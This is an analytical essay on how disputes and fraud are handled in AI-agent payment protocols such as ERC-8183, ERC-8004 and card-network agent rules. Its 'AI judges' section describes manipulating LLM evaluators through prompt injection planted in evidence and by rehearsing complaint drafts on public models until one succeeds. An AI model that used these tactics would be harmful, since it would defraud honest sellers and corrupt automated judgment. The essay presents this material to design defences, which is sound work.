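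The validation registry could provide stronger evidence, such as a second run of the same computation or a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. Nobody had put one into use on the three blockchains by the time the study ended. It would also help more with software than with physical goods, because a cryptographic proof cannot show, for example, whether a meal is vegan.

### A false refund claim under ERC-8183

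*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026), a draft standard, adds the escrow. It defines a job with three roles: a client who pays, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who decides whether the provider gets the money.

In another version of the $300 lunch for twenty, the caterer delivers four vegan meals as promised, but the customer's agent falsely claims that it didn't. The customer's agent first creates a job that names the caterer, an evaluator and an expiry time, and moves $300 into the contract. After the delivery, the caterer's agent submits a short code, typically the digital fingerprint of a file such as the packing list. From then until the job expires, only the evaluator can release the money to the caterer or send it back.

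The contract has no function for filing a complaint, so the customer's agent sends the evaluator a photograph of a cheese sandwich by email or another channel. The caterer's agent can send the packing list the same way. The fingerprint lets the evaluator check that nobody has changed the list since the delivery, but not that the list was true. The evaluator has no more information about the food than the marketplace program did in the original example.

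If the evaluator believes the photograph, the customer gets the whole $300 back, and the caterer loses the food, the labour and the payment. The customer's agent risked only its transaction fees. The evaluator doesn't have to give a reason, and it loses nothing unless it has separately put up a deposit. Crapis and colleagues provide "no dispute resolution or arbitration", so the caterer can't appeal within the system. The caterer could sue, but only after finding out who owns the customer's wallet.

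The caterer can also go unpaid without any decision from the evaluator. Once the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund, even if the caterer has already submitted the work, so the caterer can lose the payment if the evaluator is slow, broken or friendly with the customer. The draft also allows the customer to be the evaluator, in which case every false claim by the customer succeeds. The caterer's best protection is to check the evaluator and the expiry time before starting work.

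Honest customers can lose money too, because the contract can't take the payment back if the customer finds cheese an hour after the evaluator releases it. The sample code also lets operators pay the evaluator a percentage when it approves a job and nothing when it rejects one. At 1%, an evaluator would earn $3 for approving this lunch. On the *ERC-8183* discussion forum, a team that runs a test version reported switching to a fixed fee for each evaluation, which is a sensible fix.

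Developers could also add an appeal, because the evaluator can be another program on the blockchain. That program could announce a provisional decision, give the loser two days to challenge it by putting down a deposit, and only then move the money. The job would have to expire well after the appeal ended, or a dishonest customer could get a refund by dragging the appeal out.

ERC-8183 has had little real use so far, so it is too early to tell how often people will abuse it. A developer on the *ERC-8183* forum welcomed the "first production ERC-8183 deployment we're aware of". The team with the fixed fee was still on a test network, where evaluators did not yet have to put up deposits.

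### Signed instructions and card disputes

Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent address an earlier question, whether the customer authorised the purchase at all. Mastercard developed its system with Google and announced it in March 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, the system combines the customer's identity, her instructions and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record.

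If the customer signed an order for four vegan meals at up to $300, she can't later claim that she never ordered lunch, and the caterer can't claim that she never asked for vegan meals. But as TodayOnChain points out, systems like these prove that somebody approved a purchase, not that it turned out as promised, so the signed order can't show whether the delivered meals contained cheese.

A user's spending authorization may not settle what she meant. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* describes an agent that may spend up to $500 on travel and books the wrong flight. The card was valid, the agent stayed under its limit and the airline did nothing wrong. Deciding who should pay would require evidence of how the agent interpreted the request, which the card dispute process doesn't yet collect.

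Visa issued rules for agent purchases on 18 April 2026, as Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti note in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (2026). The rules hold the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". They also require defined instructions, identity checks and order confirmations kept for 120 days. TinyFish found no category for agent purchases in either Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides. The existing transaction types also don't fit a purchase that an agent makes from a new shop while its owner is asleep. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that one type is meant for purchases in which the customer takes part at the time, while the other requires an earlier purchase from the same merchant.

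The cardholder can still dispute what she received. In the United States, Regulation Z, a federal rule on consumer credit, covers disputes over goods that the buyer didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) warns that customers who merely dislike their agent's choice have a reason to claim that the goods weren't delivered as agreed. The bank investigates and credits the customer, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Large merchants can pass this risk on to the agent's payment company by contract, but a small caterer probably can't.

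American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, as reported in Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*. This spares both the customer and the merchant the loss. It could also attract a new kind of false claim, in which a customer who regrets a purchase blames the agent. American Express will need to see the customer's original instructions to tell these claims from real mistakes.

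On 2 July 2026, Visa announced that agents had made such purchases from four independent European merchants, using cards from more than 30 issuers. The announcement shows that the payments work but gives no figures on disputes.

### Better records and named arbitrators

An agent's record would be more useful if it showed what kind of work the agent had done and how carefully anyone had checked it. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate. Another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, and experts reviewed them all. The second agent is the better choice to audit a contract that holds $10 million. The system would also require collateral, which an agent could lose for poor work, and would require more from agents with weaker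 evidence.

Each entry has a field for later disputes and reversals, so the caterer could clear its record if somebody overturned the false refund, but under ERC-8183 nobody can. The cards describe only the agents that do the work, so a customer who demanded a refund for every lunch would have no card. AgentReputation is still a concept, and Chishti and colleagues list unsolved problems such as how newcomers get started and how to stop agents and reviewers from colluding.

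*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes an appeal process, which the escrow contract lacks. The August 2026 framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, covers agents that deal with other organisations' agents. For marketplaces whose members accept common rules, it recommends naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for high-value commitments. It also recommends that a person approve any irreversible or expensive purchase before an agent makes it.

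With these rules, the caterer would know in advance who would hear the case and what evidence to keep. It might photograph every box and ask the customer's agent to confirm the vegan meals at the door. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest or unwind a deal "only at human speed". Their controls also depend on members having agreed to them, so they protect strangers dealing on the open internet much less.

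### Five attacks

The ratings in this table follow from the designs' written rules and the evidence of use so far, not from tests of these attacks:

| Design | Mass false claims | Planted violations | Identity reset | Captured or deceived evaluator | Claim loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Strong: no refunds to claim | No penalties to trigger | Weak: new wallets are free | No evaluator | Weak: an agent can keep buying |
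| ERC-8004 | Weak: fake reviews cost cents or less | Weak: one rating can ruin an average | Weak: anyone can register again | Validation not yet in use | Weak: reviews can continue without limit |
| ERC-8183 | Weak: a false claim risks no deposit | Weak: a rival can create and reject jobs | Weak: a new wallet has no history | Weak: no appeal | Strong within a job, weak across jobs |
| Signed orders and card disputes | Partial: disproves "I never ordered it" | Partial: shows who placed the order | Strong if the issuer knows the cardholder | Partial: the merchant can respond | Partial: a new charge allows a new dispute |
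| AgentReputation | Weak: no record of buyers' claims | Partial: records later reversals | Partial: newcomers post more collateral | Partial: suggests random reviewers | No rule |
| Framework by Reid and colleagues | Partial: agreed standards of evidence | Partial: the target can go to an arbitrator | Strong if identities are permanent | Partial: an arbitrator can reverse errors | Partial: automatic limits and pauses |

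Under ERC-8183, a rival could plant a job without the caterer's cooperation. It would create a job that names the caterer as provider, appoint itself as evaluator, deposit the money, reject the job and get everything back. Crapis and colleagues suggest that a rejection should count as a negative or neutral signal about the provider, depending on the reason and on who rejected the job. If reputation software counted every rejection against the provider, the caterer would have a record of failure on a job it had never accepted. The sample code lets only the provider set a price, but it accepts jobs with a price of zero, so the attack would work there too. Reputation software could prevent this by counting only jobs for which the provider submitted something.

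Fake praise, which closed the rifle-scope seller's Amazon shop for weeks, would be cheap under ERC-8004. If a marketplace suspended agents whose reviewers looked coordinated, a rival on Base could try to get the caterer suspended by funding 100 wallets from one source and having them all praise the caterer. This would cost about 27 cents.

ERC-8183 only partly stops the loop in the original lunch example, because it prevents a second refund for the same job but not further invoices outside the contract. To stop those too, the two owners would need to accept that the evaluator's decision settles the debt as well as the escrow.

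Identity reset is the hardest of the five for an open system. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments, limits the total trust that honest agents extend to a group of connected accounts. If outsiders trust the group with $100 in total, its owner cannot raise that limit by adding a thousand fake members. This disadvantages honest newcomers, as in Friedman and Resnick's game.

### AI judges

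Many of these designs need a judge to settle disputes, and for small purchases the judge will usually have to be an AI model. Ten minutes of review by a person who earns $30 an hour costs $5, about 15 times the average x402 payment. Even card disputes, which involve larger sums, have become hard to handle. Visa processed a record 106 million of them in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to Constantine Cannon's *Payments News Update April 10* (2026).

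A developer on the *ERC-8183* forum described an evaluator that asks Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek to judge each piece of work. In one test, two models approved the work and the third found too little evidence. The evaluator rejected the job because the result fell below its threshold.

If this means that all three models must agree, the rule protects buyers but harms sellers. If each model correctly approves good work 90% of the time and the models make their mistakes independently, all three would approve good work only 73% of the time, and more than a quarter of honest sellers would go unpaid. With a simple majority, 97% would be paid, but more bad work would also be approved. If each model wrongly approves bad work 20% of the time, a majority would approve it in about 10% of cases, compared with fewer than 1% when all three must agree. In practice the models would share some mistakes,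 so a panel would help less than these figures suggest.

A buyer who wants a false refund from this panel needs to persuade only one of the three models, and can test a complaint on the same public models before filing it. If a model wrongly accepts one false draft in 20, a buyer who tries 20 different drafts has about a 64% chance of finding one that works. The evaluator sees only the final version. Filing fees and deposits don't discourage this testing, because it happens on the buyer's own computer.

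Companies are starting to sell tools that help merchants write dispute replies. FX News Group's *Visa introduces six new dispute resolution tools* describes a Visa product, still in a pilot, that drafts these replies with AI and predicts their chances of winning. This could save honest merchants a lot of time, but if the prediction changes with the wording, a dishonest merchant could keep rewriting a reply until its predicted chances improved.

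Claimants can also use prompt injection to give the judge orders instead of arguments. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A photograph's caption or a packing list could contain similar commands. Reid and colleagues suggest having a separate agent, with no power to act, rephrase outside material before another agent relies on it. That should remove many hidden commands and some of the polished wording, but it would not correct false claims.

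The better defence is to rely on evidence that good writing can't change. An evaluator can run a piece of software, compare a delivery scan with the order, or check how many refunds the customer has claimed that month. The marketplace can also choose the judge at random after both sides have submitted their evidence, so that neither side knows which model to practise on. A developer on the *ERC-8183* forum proposed random assignment to stop clients from picking a friendly evaluator. A person should still review a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones.

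### Open protocols or platforms

One argument for open protocols is that a new agent can begin trading without a company's permission and keep its reviews if it leaves a platform. Chishti and colleagues add that an operator can quietly delete records from its own log but not from a blockchain. Outsiders can also look for abuse because the data are public, which is how Ling and colleagues could count the fake payments and Xiong and colleagues could count the suspicious reviewers.

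A platform has the advantage when something goes wrong. Gatta and colleagues point out that it can require a verified payment method or business documents, keep an account's history and exclude the account's owner. It can also reverse a mistake after the money has moved.

The choice is less stark in practice because central companies tend to emerge in open systems too. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) reports that Coinbase handled far more x402 payments than any other facilitator in late 2025, and that only 7% of the servers in its data used more than one facilitator. A popular ERC-8183 evaluator could become just as powerful. Sellers would have to satisfy it to get paid, but it would have no duty to explain its decisions or hear appeals.

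Speed makes mistakes harder to reverse in either kind of market. If an agent sells 1,000 items an hour at 32 cents each and every buyer has 24 hours to cancel, $7,680 of its sales can still be cancelled at any time. Cancellation also works badly for things a buyer can't return. A customer can eat a lunch or copy a dataset and then cancel, unless she has to give a reason and somebody checks it. Reid and colleagues are therefore right to reserve cancellation periods for large commitments. Occasionally losing the 32 cents paid for a forecast costs less than any procedure for recovering it.

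Deposits create a similar problem for small users. If 99% of false refund claims on a 32-cent purchase succeeded, deterring them would take a deposit of almost $32. A marketplace could accept one standing deposit for all of a customer's claims, as long as it limited how many could be open at once. Evaluators need larger deposits. An evaluator that has put up $1,000 but is judging fifty $300 jobs controls $15,000, so a bribe could easily be worth more than the deposit.

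For purchases like the lunch, a platform or card network is the safer choice for now, mainly because it can identify the customer and return the caterer's money. Open payments make more sense for data and computing that cost a few cents. A platform could still copy the best feature of the open systems by publishing its refund decisions with names removed, so outsiders could check them.
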